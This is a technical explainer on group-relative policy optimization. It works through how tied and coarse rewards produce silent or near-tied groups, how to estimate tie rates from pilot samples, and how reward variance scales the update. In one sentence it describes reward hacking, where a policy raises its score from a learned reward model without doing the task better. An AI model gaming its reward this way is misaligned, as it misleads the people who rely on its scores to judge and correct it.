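# Tied and coarse rewards in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO)

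## How GRPO turns a group of scores into an update

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models. For each training question, it samples several answers from the model and scores them. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it to train the reasoning models of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Many newer methods, such as *SpeCal* (2026), build on it.

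GRPO compares the scores of answers to the same question, so ties are a problem. Many common scores are coarse, such as a program's right-or-wrong mark or a judge's whole number from 1 to 10, and several answers often tie as a result. If all of them tie, the comparison provides no training signal. If the scores differ only slightly, the arithmetic can amplify that difference into an update of ordinary size. Both effects follow from a short formula.

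### Policy, rollout, verifier and policy gradient

The policy is the language model. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training changes those probabilities by changing the model's parameters. A rollout is one complete answer, or one complete run of an agent, that the trainer samples from the policy. The G rollouts for the same prompt form a group. A verifier is the program or model that scores a rollout, and the score is the reward.

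A policy gradient uses rewards to update a model's parameters. For each rollout, the gradient of its log-probability is the direction to shift the parameters to make that rollout more likely. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, multiplies each rollout's direction by its reward and averages the results. This estimate is noisy, partly because a reward depends on the difficulty of the prompt as well as the quality of the answer. To reduce the noise, it is standard to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt, from each reward. The result is the advantage, a signed weight that determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the rollout's probability.

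Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives this from the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, which means that giving every answer the same weight produces an average update of zero.

### Why GRPO has no value model

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early training on human feedback, takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. *DeepSeekMath* drops the value model partly because it is usually about as large as the policy and so takes a lot of memory and computation. The value model also has to be accurate at every token, even though the reward usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a model reasoning at length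 may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer.

GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Every answer in the group responds to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out of the comparison. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), using the average saves roughly half of the training memory and compute.

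The evidence on accuracy is weaker. DeepSeek, which devised GRPO, compared the two algorithms using one model with 16 billion parameters on one benchmark, a set of competition problems called MATH. With one hyperparameter at its usual value, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close once DeepSeek tuned that hyperparameter. This supports the claim that GRPO takes fewer computing resources and is easier to tune, but it is little evidence on whether GRPO can reach higher accuracy than a well-tuned PPO.

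### One training step

A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the current model samples G answers, and the trainer records the probability that the model gave to each token. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. According to Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 8 and 16 are the conventional sizes. The verifier then scores every answer, and the trainer computes the advantages:

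$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $\mu$ is their mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* lacks it, but *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) includes it, and software libraries commonly set it to 0.000001. Papers tend to write it as $\varepsilon$, which they also use for the clipping width below.

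Subtracting $\mu$ centers the rewards. Dividing by $\sigma$, called standard-deviation normalization, puts every group on the same scale. The advantages therefore stay the same if we add the same number to every reward in a group, or if we multiply every reward by the same positive number, apart from the tiny effect of $\delta$ when multiplying.

Implementations differ in ways that change the advantages. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) computes the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents with a framework that by default pools the rewards from every step of every rollout, so four rollouts of 50 steps form one pool of 200 rewards. Advantages from two papers are comparable only if both used the same convention.

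Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. A correct solution with a pointless detour in the middle has its detour reinforced along with the rest. For each token the trainer then forms the ratio $\rho$, the token's probability under the model as it now stands divided by the probability recorded at sampling, and adjusts the parameters to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

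averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the group.

The first part is the clipped update, which GRPO takes from PPO. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad answer stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives about 20% as the typical range. Practice varies widely, though. *DeepSeek-R1* reports $\varepsilon$ = 10 for its first reinforcement learning stage, which lets a probability rise to eleven times its earlier value and sets no effective lower limit.

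Clipping has no effect until the model changes, because the ratio starts at exactly 1. In its 2024 work, DeepSeek made a single update per batch of samples, so clipping had no effect. For its later reasoning models, it generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, so the model had already changed by the time it trained on the second and later batches.

The second part is an optional penalty on drift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current model has moved from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. GRPO estimates it at each token as

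$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and reference models give to the token. The estimate is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the trainer also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The language models OLMo 3 and Magistral dispense with the penalty altogether, as Wang and colleagues report, and neither divides by the standard deviation of the individual group.

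PPO, as usually applied to language models, subtracts its KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the reward, so two answers with the same verdict have exactly the same reward when advantages are computed. Including the penalty in the reward would break almost all of these ties.

### Where coarse scores come from

Ties were not much of an issue in GRPO's first application because *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a learned reward model, whose real-valued outputs are rarely equal. For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek switched to fixed rules because it had found that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but they return few distinct values, so ties are more common.

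The most common rule is an exact-answer check. DeepSeek's training data included 26,000 mathematics problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference and 0 for any other. For code, the verifier runs unit tests. The reward has two possible values if the code must pass every test, and at most n + 1 if the reward is the fraction of n tests passed. Format rules check whether an answer has the required layout, such as reasoning inside one pair of tags and the result inside another. The sample format and exact-match functions in *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used Hugging Face training library, return only 1.0 or 0.0.

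Adding two coarse scores can still leave ties. DeepSeek summed its accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. If each is 0 or 1, the sum has three possible values, and a correct answer in the wrong format ties with a wrong answer in the right format.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Formal proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle can determine it for proofs written in their own languages, but the basic verdict is again binary, so a proof with one faulty step scores the same as nonsense. A logical solver's verdict is only slightly finer, since it may report that a conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither.

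When no program can check an answer, trainers use rubrics and language-model judges to score it. A rubric of ten equally weighted yes-or-no points allows eleven scores. An integer scale from 1 to 10 allows ten, and fewer in practice if the judge uses only some of them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) contrasts its rubric reward with a binary one, but its training setup still resamples groups whose scores are all equal, so finer scores evidently do not rule out complete ties.

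### A group of eight, worked through

Suppose a model answers one problem eight times and gets it right three times. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 3/8 = 0.375. Each correct answer scores 0.625 above the mean and each wrong answer 0.375 below it. The squared deviations add up to 3 × 0.3906 + 5 × 0.1406 = 1.875. Dividing by 8 gives a variance of 0.2344, so the standard deviation is 0.484.

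Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = 1.291, and each wrong answer has −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.775. The advantages sum to zero across the group, since 3 × 1.291 equals 5 × 0.775 up to rounding. If the standard deviation were computed by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, the advantages would be 1.208 and −0.725.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and every deviation is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula divides zero by $\delta$ and returns zero. Without $\delta$ it would divide zero by zero, which is undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard implementations in setting the advantages to zero by rule. The zeros come from subtracting the mean, so they would remain if the trainer skipped the division. When all eight answers are correct, plain REINFORCE with no baseline would raise the probability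 of each one.

### Silent groups, partly tied groups and near-ties

A group is silent when all its rollouts have the same reward, which makes every advantage zero. Such a group contributes nothing to the part of the update that comes from rewards. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that a KL penalty can still pull the model back toward the reference model. Some trainers also add a bonus for keeping the model's choices varied, which still acts when the advantages are zero.

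A partly tied group contains some equal rewards and at least one that differs. With right-or-wrong scoring, any group of three or more that contains both right and wrong answers is partly tied. In the worked example, the three correct answers tie with one another, as do the five wrong ones. The update separates right from wrong but makes no distinction within either set, so an elegant solution and a lucky guess both receive an advantage of 1.291.

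A near-tie is a group whose rewards differ only by amounts too small to matter for the task. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and one earns a bonus of 0.01 for being short. That answer gets almost exactly the advantage it would have gotten for being the only correct answer in the group.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Higher advantage | Lower advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
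| Eight 1s, or eight 0s | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three 1s, five 0s | 0.375 | 0.484 | 1.291 | −0.775 |
| One 1, seven 0s | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.646 | −0.378 |
| One 0.01, seven 0s | 0.00125 | 0.0033 | 2.645 | −0.378 |

Near-ties arise in practice. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation task in which the reward for an item was the share of people who had named it. When one list in a group hit an item that only one of 40 people had named, it received the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. Training with this reward diverged on one model. On another, with an added control on length, it ran normally and matched a 0-or-1 reward, so near-ties don't always make training diverge. Wang gave agents a small side reward for predicting what they would observe next, and found that cutting its coefficient tenfold barely changed the size of the advantages.

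The constant $\delta$ offers little protection, since 0.000001 is far smaller than even the spread of 0.0033 in the last row. A trainer can instead set a minimum spread. The advantage function in ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage* module has an optional threshold and skips any group whose standard deviation is at or below it. Choosing the threshold requires knowledge of the task, because a gap of 0.01 may come from a stray formatting bonus in one reward and from passing an extra test in another.

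## Counting the ties a reward produces

A trainer can estimate how often a reward will tie by sampling and scoring the model's answers before training. Without this count, a failed run is hard to diagnose. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 safety prompts and began to learn only after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. Groups in which every answer ties are a plausible cause, since a harmful request can draw eight clean refusals that all score 1, but the paper does not report how many groups tied, so this explanation is untested.

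### Tied pairs and silent groups

Suppose that, on a given prompt, the model's answers receive reward level $k$ with probability $q_k$. Two independent rollouts both land on level $k$ with probability $q_k^2$, and all $G$ rollouts in a group land on it with probability $q_k^G$. Adding over the levels gives

$$P(\text{two rollouts tie}) = \sum_k q_k^2, \qquad P(\text{silent group}) = \sum_k q_k^G$$

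The left-hand formula also gives the expected tied-pair share, the fraction of the $G(G-1)/2$ pairs in a group that have equal rewards. This expected share does not depend on group size. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found the tied-pair share almost constant for groups of 2 to 32 rollouts. The silent share falls as groups grow. For a right-or-wrong reward with solve rate $p$ (the chance that an answer is correct), the silent share is $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

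If a model solves a problem 90% of the time and each group has eight rollouts, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.9⁸ = 0.430. The chance that all eight are wrong is negligible, so 43% of groups are silent. The tied-pair share is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A solve rate of 10% gives the same two shares, with all-wrong groups in place of all-correct ones. Bringing the silent share below 5% would take 29 rollouts per group at either solve rate, and 299 at a solve rate of 99%.

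With a five-level reward whose levels have probabilities 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, about 17% of groups of eight are fully tied, meaning all eight answers get the same reward, and 65% of pairs tie. These figures are lower than the earlier 43% and 82% mainly because the most common level holds 80% of the answers instead of 90%. A right-or-wrong reward with a solve rate of 80% also leaves 17% of groups fully tied, and 68% of its pairs tie. Dividing the other 20% of answers among four levels therefore reduces tied pairs by less than three percentage points and barely changes the share of fully tied groups.

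| Reward | Tied pairs | Silent, G = 8 | Silent, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, p = 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| Right or wrong, p = 0.8 | 68% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| Right or wrong, p = 0.9 | 82% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| Right or wrong, p = 0.99 | 98% | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Five levels: 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 65% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| Five levels, 0.2 each | 20% | 0.001% | below 0.001% |

The silent share depends largely on the probability of the most common reward level, $q_{\max}$, and lies between $q_{\max}^G$ and $q_{\max}^{G-1}$. For the uneven five-level reward, that range is 16.8% to 21.0%. Splitting a level in two never adds ties, but splitting a rarely used level removes very few. If a judge gives most answers 8 out of 10, a finer scale helps only if it separates those answers from one another.

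If a reward uses L levels equally often, the tied-pair share is 1/L, so the reciprocal of the tied-pair share gives an effective number of levels. The uneven reward above has five levels, but its effective number is about 1.5.

### Estimating the rates from a pilot sample

The probabilities differ from prompt to prompt, so the trainer should compute the silent share for each prompt and then average the shares. Averaging the solve rates first can give a very inaccurate estimate. Suppose half the prompts have a solve rate of 90% and half have 10%, so the mean is 50%. With that mean, the formula predicts that 0.8% of groups of eight will be silent, but the true share is 43%.

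Small pilots cause a different error. The obvious method is to sample $M$ answers per prompt, treat the observed fractions as the true probabilities and apply the formula. This overestimates the silent share, because a small sample often looks more uniform than the model really is. With a true solve rate of 90% and eight pilot answers, the method predicts 58% on average instead of 43%. The remedy is to count how many of the possible groups within the pilot sample would tie. If $n_k$ of the $M$ answers landed on level $k$, the estimates are

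$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{M(M-1)} \ \text{ for tied pairs}, \qquad \frac{\sum_k \binom{n_k}{G}}{\binom{M}{G}} \ \text{ for silent groups}$$

Both estimates are correct on average, but the one for silent groups needs at least $G$ pilot answers per prompt, and more than $G$ for a precise estimate on any one prompt.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports an experiment on prompts that the model Qwen3-4B-Base had solved exactly once in eight attempts, 50 from each of two mathematics datasets. When 128 answers were sampled for each prompt, the solve rate was below one in eight for 24 of the 50 prompts from one dataset and 15 of the 50 from the other. A pilot with eight answers per prompt can therefore give a usable average over thousands of prompts, but only a rough estimate for any single prompt.

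Using the same formula to choose individual prompts is more demanding. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes a method that estimates, before the main run, each prompt's chance of producing a unanimous group at the run's group size. The method then favors prompts likely to give mixed groups, without changing the reward or the GRPO update.

All of these formulas assume that the rollouts in a group are independent. Ordinary sampling satisfies this, but a trainer can also coordinate the samples to cover more of the model's possible answers. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) reports that coordinated sampling produced fewer silent groups than independent sampling throughout training. The independent-draw formula would overstate the number of silent groups for such a trainer.

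### The count on Big-Math

In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) collected about 250,000 math problems with checkable answers and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small 2024 model. Bay and Yearick calculated the share of silent groups from the solve rates recorded in a processed copy of the dataset, which contains 215,608 problems. For the smaller group sizes, they also drew groups directly from the 64 recorded answers.

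| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula applied to recorded solve rates | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
| Groups drawn from recorded answers | 59% | 43% | 30% | – | – |

At the conventional group size of eight, then, more than two in five groups would give the model no information about correctness, because of how difficulty is spread across the problems. Albalak and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B solved 36.5% of the problems in the full collection less than a fifth of the time and 28.6% more than four fifths of the time. Relatively few problems fall in between, where groups of all-correct or all-incorrect answers are rare.

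Bay and Yearick describe 11.2% of the problems as silent at any group size: the 4.0% that the model never solved in 64 attempts and the 7.2% that it always solved. This holds only if the true solve rates of these problems are exactly 0% and 100%. A problem with a true solve rate of 1% has a 53% chance of yielding no correct answer in 64 attempts, but a large enough group would almost certainly contain one.

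The 17% at G = 64 is also too high. The 64 recorded answers to each problem form a group of 64, and only 11.2% of those groups were silent. The formula overestimates the share because it treats the recorded solve rates as exact, which is the same small-pilot error. So 11.2% is the better estimate for groups of 64, and the share that would stay silent at every size is probably smaller.

A larger group is less likely to have all its rewards tied, but the same number of answers yields fewer mixed groups. For 64 answers spread over 16 problems in groups of four, the formula gives about 6.6 mixed groups. This falls to 4.5 with groups of eight and 2.7 with groups of sixteen. However, a larger group estimates the average reward on its prompt more precisely, so the number of mixed groups is not the only consideration.

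These percentages describe one model on one filtered collection. Albalak and colleagues removed most problems that neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Llama-3.1-405B could solve. They also rewrote some multiple-choice questions as open ones and dropped those that the 8B model got right every time. Both removals took out problems that would have produced silent groups for Llama-3.1-8B, so an unfiltered collection would probably produce more such groups.

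A low silent share is not always good, as their reason for removing multiple-choice questions also shows. A model that cannot solve a four-option question still guesses correctly about 25% of the time, so only 10% of groups of eight are silent. If it could not solve the open version at all, every group would be silent. But training on the mixed groups from the multiple-choice version reinforces lucky guesses and any faulty reasoning that preceded them.

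The count also goes out of date as the model learns, which is a reason to repeat it during training. Bay and Yearick simulated GRPO on 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable solve rate, with starting difficulties drawn from Big-Math. The silent share rose toward 100% as the simulated model learned to solve its prompts, and the formula predicted this share almost perfectly. That close match is expected because the simulation drew its answers independently, as the formula assumes.

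### Midranks, tau-a and tau-b

Statisticians faced a similar problem when judges could not separate some of the items they were ranking. Kendall's *The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (1945) compared two ways of adjusting a rank correlation for ties. A rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same items agree. The difference between the two adjustments helps explain what GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation.

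Tied items usually get their midrank, the average of the places they would have occupied. For example, in Rider's *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data* (1952), two items that share fourth and fifth place each get 4½, and four items that share places two to five each get 3½. In a group of eight answers, three of them correct, the correct answers share places one to three and each get rank 2, while the wrong ones share places four to eight and each get rank 6.

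Midranks leave the average rank unchanged but reduce the spread. The ranks 1 to $n$ have variance $(n^2-1)/12$. Giving $t$ items the same midrank removes the differences among them, which lowers the sum of squared deviations by $(t^3-t)/12$. The variance with ties is therefore

$$\frac{(n^3-n)-\sum (t^3-t)}{12n}$$

with one term in the sum for each set of tied items. For the group of eight this is (504 − 24 − 120)/96 = 3.75, compared with 5.25 if nothing tied.

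With right-or-wrong rewards, the midranks of correct and wrong answers always differ by $G/2$, so the ranks are a linear function of the rewards with a negative slope. Centering the ranks, dividing by their standard deviation and flipping the sign gives 1.291 and −0.775, the same GRPO advantages as in the earlier worked example. Replacing a binary reward with ranks therefore has no effect under standard GRPO.

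Kendall's own coefficient, tau, compares items two at a time. A pair scores +1 if both rankings put it in the same order, −1 if they put it in opposite orders and 0 if either ranking ties it. Let $S$ be the total score, $N = n(n-1)/2$ the number of pairs, and $T_X$ and $T_Y$ the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. A set of $t$ tied items contributes $t(t-1)/2$ tied pairs. The two versions of tau are

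$$\tau_a = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{S}{\sqrt{(N-T_X)(N-T_Y)}}$$

*The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) explains when to use tau-a and when to use tau-b. Tau-a measures accuracy against a true order. A judge who ties two items has failed to find their order, so the pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. Tau-b measures agreement between two judges when no true order is available. A tied pair then gives no evidence of agreement or disagreement, so tau-b reduces the denominator to account for it.

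In one of their examples, a judge ranks six items that have a known order and ties three of them. The judge orders nine of the 15 pairs correctly, reverses three and ties three, so tau-a is 6/15 = 0.40. This equals the average tau over all six ways of breaking the ties. On the same rankings, tau-b would be 6/√(15 × 12) = 0.45. If the judge tied everything, tau-a would be 0 and tau-b would be undefined, because its denominator would be zero. GRPO has the same problem in a silent group, where the standard deviation it divides by is zero.

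Near-ties fit awkwardly into this scheme because they do not always divide rewards into separate sets. Urbano and Marrero point out that ties defined by a threshold are not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.05, a reward of 0.50 ties with 0.54, and 0.54 ties with 0.58, but 0.50 does not tie with 0.58. A trainer can avoid this problem by counting pairs of rewards that differ by no more than the tolerance, or by checking whether the highest and lowest rewards in the group do.

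### Untied pairs and the group's variance

For any set of rewards, adding the squared differences over all pairs gives $G^2$ times the variance:

$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)^2 = G^2\sigma^2$$

If rewards are 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 for a pair with one correct and one wrong answer, and 0 for a tied pair. A group with $k$ correct answers has $k(G-k)$ untied pairs, so

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}$$

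With three correct answers out of eight, 15 of the 28 pairs are untied. Dividing 15 by 64, the square of the group size, gives the variance found earlier, 0.234. For a given group size, the number of untied pairs therefore determines the quantity GRPO uses to normalize its rewards.

The update can also be written in pairs. Let $s_i$ be the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability, the direction that makes it more likely. Before any clipping or KL penalty, the update without the division is

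$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i-\mu)\,s_i = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j)$$

Each untied pair moves the model toward the correct answer and away from the wrong one. Tied pairs add nothing to the sum, but the divisor stays at $G^2$ however many there are, which resembles tau-a. The match is closer if the baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the others, because the divisor is then $G(G-1)$, exactly twice the number of pairs. Bay and Yearick show that this leave-one-out baseline multiplies every centered reward by the same constant, $G/(G-1)$, so the choice between the two baselines matters little.

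Dividing by $\sigma$ changes the divisor from $G^2$ to $G\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, which shrinks as the number of untied pairs falls. Tau-b's denominator behaves similarly if only one of the two rankings contains ties, because it is then $\sqrt{N}$ times the square root of the number of untied pairs. In a group of eight, going from four correct answers to one reduces the untied pairs from 16 to 7, so both GRPO's divisor and tau-b's denominator fall by 34%.

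The analogy with tau-b is limited because the GRPO update is not a correlation and has no fixed bounds. Tau-b corrects for ties in both rankings, which keeps it between −1 and 1. GRPO has only one set of scores to correct, and the other factor in each pair is a difference between gradients, which can have any length.

Tau also ignores the size of a difference, while GRPO generally does not, except in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation in such a group keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the gap. With three rollouts scoring 1, 0.01 and 0, the advantages are 1.41, −0.70 and −0.72, so the two low-scoring rollouts get nearly the same advantage. Replacing the scores with ranks would space the advantages evenly, at 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

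Tau-a and tau-b both treat a tie as a judge's failure to see a difference. Urbano and Marrero note that Kendall mentioned the possibility that tied items really are equal but did not work it out. They suggest that a judge who ranks one of two equal items above the other should lose credit. GRPO has no such penalty, so if a small bonus separates two equally good correct answers, the update favors the one with the higher reward.

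## How ties change the size of the update

With right-or-wrong rewards, the number of correct answers in a group determines every advantage in it. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, and write $\hat p = k/G$ for that share. The mean reward is $\hat p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. A correct answer scores $1-\hat p$ above the mean and a wrong one scores $\hat p$ below it, so dividing by the standard deviation gives

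$$A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

The rarer outcome, correct or wrong, gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer gets √7 ≈ 2.65 and a lone wrong answer gets −2.65. These advantages weight individual answers, and the size of the group's update depends on the combined effect of all eight.

### The group's spread multiplies the update

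As before, let $s_i$ be the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability. Write $\bar s_+$ for its average over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ for its average over the wrong ones. Consider an on-policy step, meaning one taken before the model has changed since sampling, so that clipping has no effect, and leave out the KL penalty. The correct answers make up a share $\hat p$ of the group and the wrong ones a share $1-\hat p$, so the update is

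$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \hat p A_+ \bar s_+ + (1-\hat p) A_- \bar s_-$$

Substituting the two advantages, $\hat p A_+$ equals $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ and $(1-\hat p)A_-$ equals the same number with a minus sign. That number is the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, and therefore

$$g = \sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The update moves the model from the wrong answers toward the correct ones, and its multiplier is $\sigma$, the same standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Without the division, the advantages are $1-\hat p$ and $-\hat p$. Multiplying each by the share of answers that receive it gives a product of size $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so the multiplier is $\sigma^2$.

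The proof needs no special property of the gradients, so it also holds when the trainer averages each answer's gradient over its tokens. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) extends the result to later updates on the same batch. For those updates, the clipped objective is $\sigma$ times the difference between two averages of the probability ratio $\rho$. The first is over correct answers, with each ratio capped at $1+\varepsilon$, and the second is over wrong answers, with each ratio raised to $1-\varepsilon$ if it is lower.

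| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |

Because $\sigma^2$ is proportional to the number of untied pairs, halving that number cuts the multiplier by 29% if GRPO divides advantages by $\sigma$ and by 50% if it doesn't.

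The size of the update depends on the number of correct answers as well as the advantage of each. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and contributes 2.65/8 = 0.331 to the average. In an even split, each of the four correct answers has an advantage of only 1, but together they contribute 4/8 = 0.5. The group with one success therefore has 66% of the multiplier of the evenly split group. It would have 44% if the advantages were not divided by the group's standard deviation.

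The contrast is sharper in larger groups. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tabulates advantages and standard deviations for several group sizes. When only one of 64 answers is correct, its advantage is 7.94, but the group's multiplier is only 0.124.

Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the length of the update, which is exact only if the gap $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ has length 1. In a language model the gap varies from group to group, but for a given prompt and model its expected value does not depend on how many sampled answers were correct. A group with one success therefore moves the model, on average, 66% as far in the useful direction as an evenly split group from the same prompt.

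The random part of the update does not shrink in the same way. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group the same sum of squared advantages. If the answers' gradients scatter equally widely, every mixed group adds the same amount of noise, so a lone success gives a weaker signal than an even split but just as much noise.

### What GRPO maximizes

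Let $p$ be the model's true solve rate on a prompt, as opposed to the share $\hat p$ observed in one group. The average log-probability gradient of a correct answer is $\nabla p / p$. For a wrong answer, it is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, because the probability of being wrong falls as fast as $p$ rises. The difference between these averages is $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$, and the expected GRPO update is this difference times the expected value of $\sigma$.

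In a very large group, $\sigma$ settles at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the expected update becomes

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

In this limit, GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts, while an update without the division raises the average of $p$. Davis and Recht (2025) derived this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) reached it independently in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* by rewriting GRPO's advantages as weights on the gradient. Both derivations use the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability, so they are only approximate for a trainer that averages over tokens. They also leave out clipping and the KL penalty.

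The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the difficulty weight, which determines how much a small gain in solve rate counts in GRPO at the current rate $p$. It is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Raising a solve rate from 1% to 6% adds 0.29 to the arcsine objective, while raising one from 47.5% to 52.5% adds 0.10. Both gains add 0.05 to the plain solve rate.

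Extreme prompts need not dominate training, because the same parameter change usually moves their solve rates less. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, one adjustable number controls each prompt's solve rate, and $\nabla p$ equals $p(1-p)$. The large-group update is then 0.22 for a prompt with a 5% solve rate and 0.50 for one with a 50% solve rate. Without the division, the updates would be 0.05 and 0.25. The division therefore raises the harder prompt's update from 19% to 44% of the other's.

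Bay and Yearick use the solve rates recorded in Big-Math to calculate how much of the total update different prompts would supply. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards would raise the share from prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share from prompts solved 40% to 60% of the time would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%. In simulated groups of eight, the share from the extreme prompts rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

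The extra weight is not necessarily desirable. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform of the solve rate to the solve rate itself. They point out that with a single prompt, or with a model flexible enough to solve every prompt, all increasing transforms have the same best solution and differ at most in how training reaches it. They compare choosing a transform to choosing a loss function for a classifier, where the best choice depends on the task.

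Their argument assumes that each answer's reward is fixed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies a diversity bonus, which makes an answer's reward depend on the rest of its group. With this bonus, training settles on a mix of two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted the predicted mix by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the prediction for groups of four and eight. For such rewards, the division changes where training ends as well as the path it takes.

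### The shortfall in groups of ordinary size

The arcsine objective describes a limit that few training runs approach. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which derives the same objective, warns that real groups add sampling noise and are sometimes silent. The exact expected update for a group of size $G$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{k(G-k)}\big]}{G\,p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

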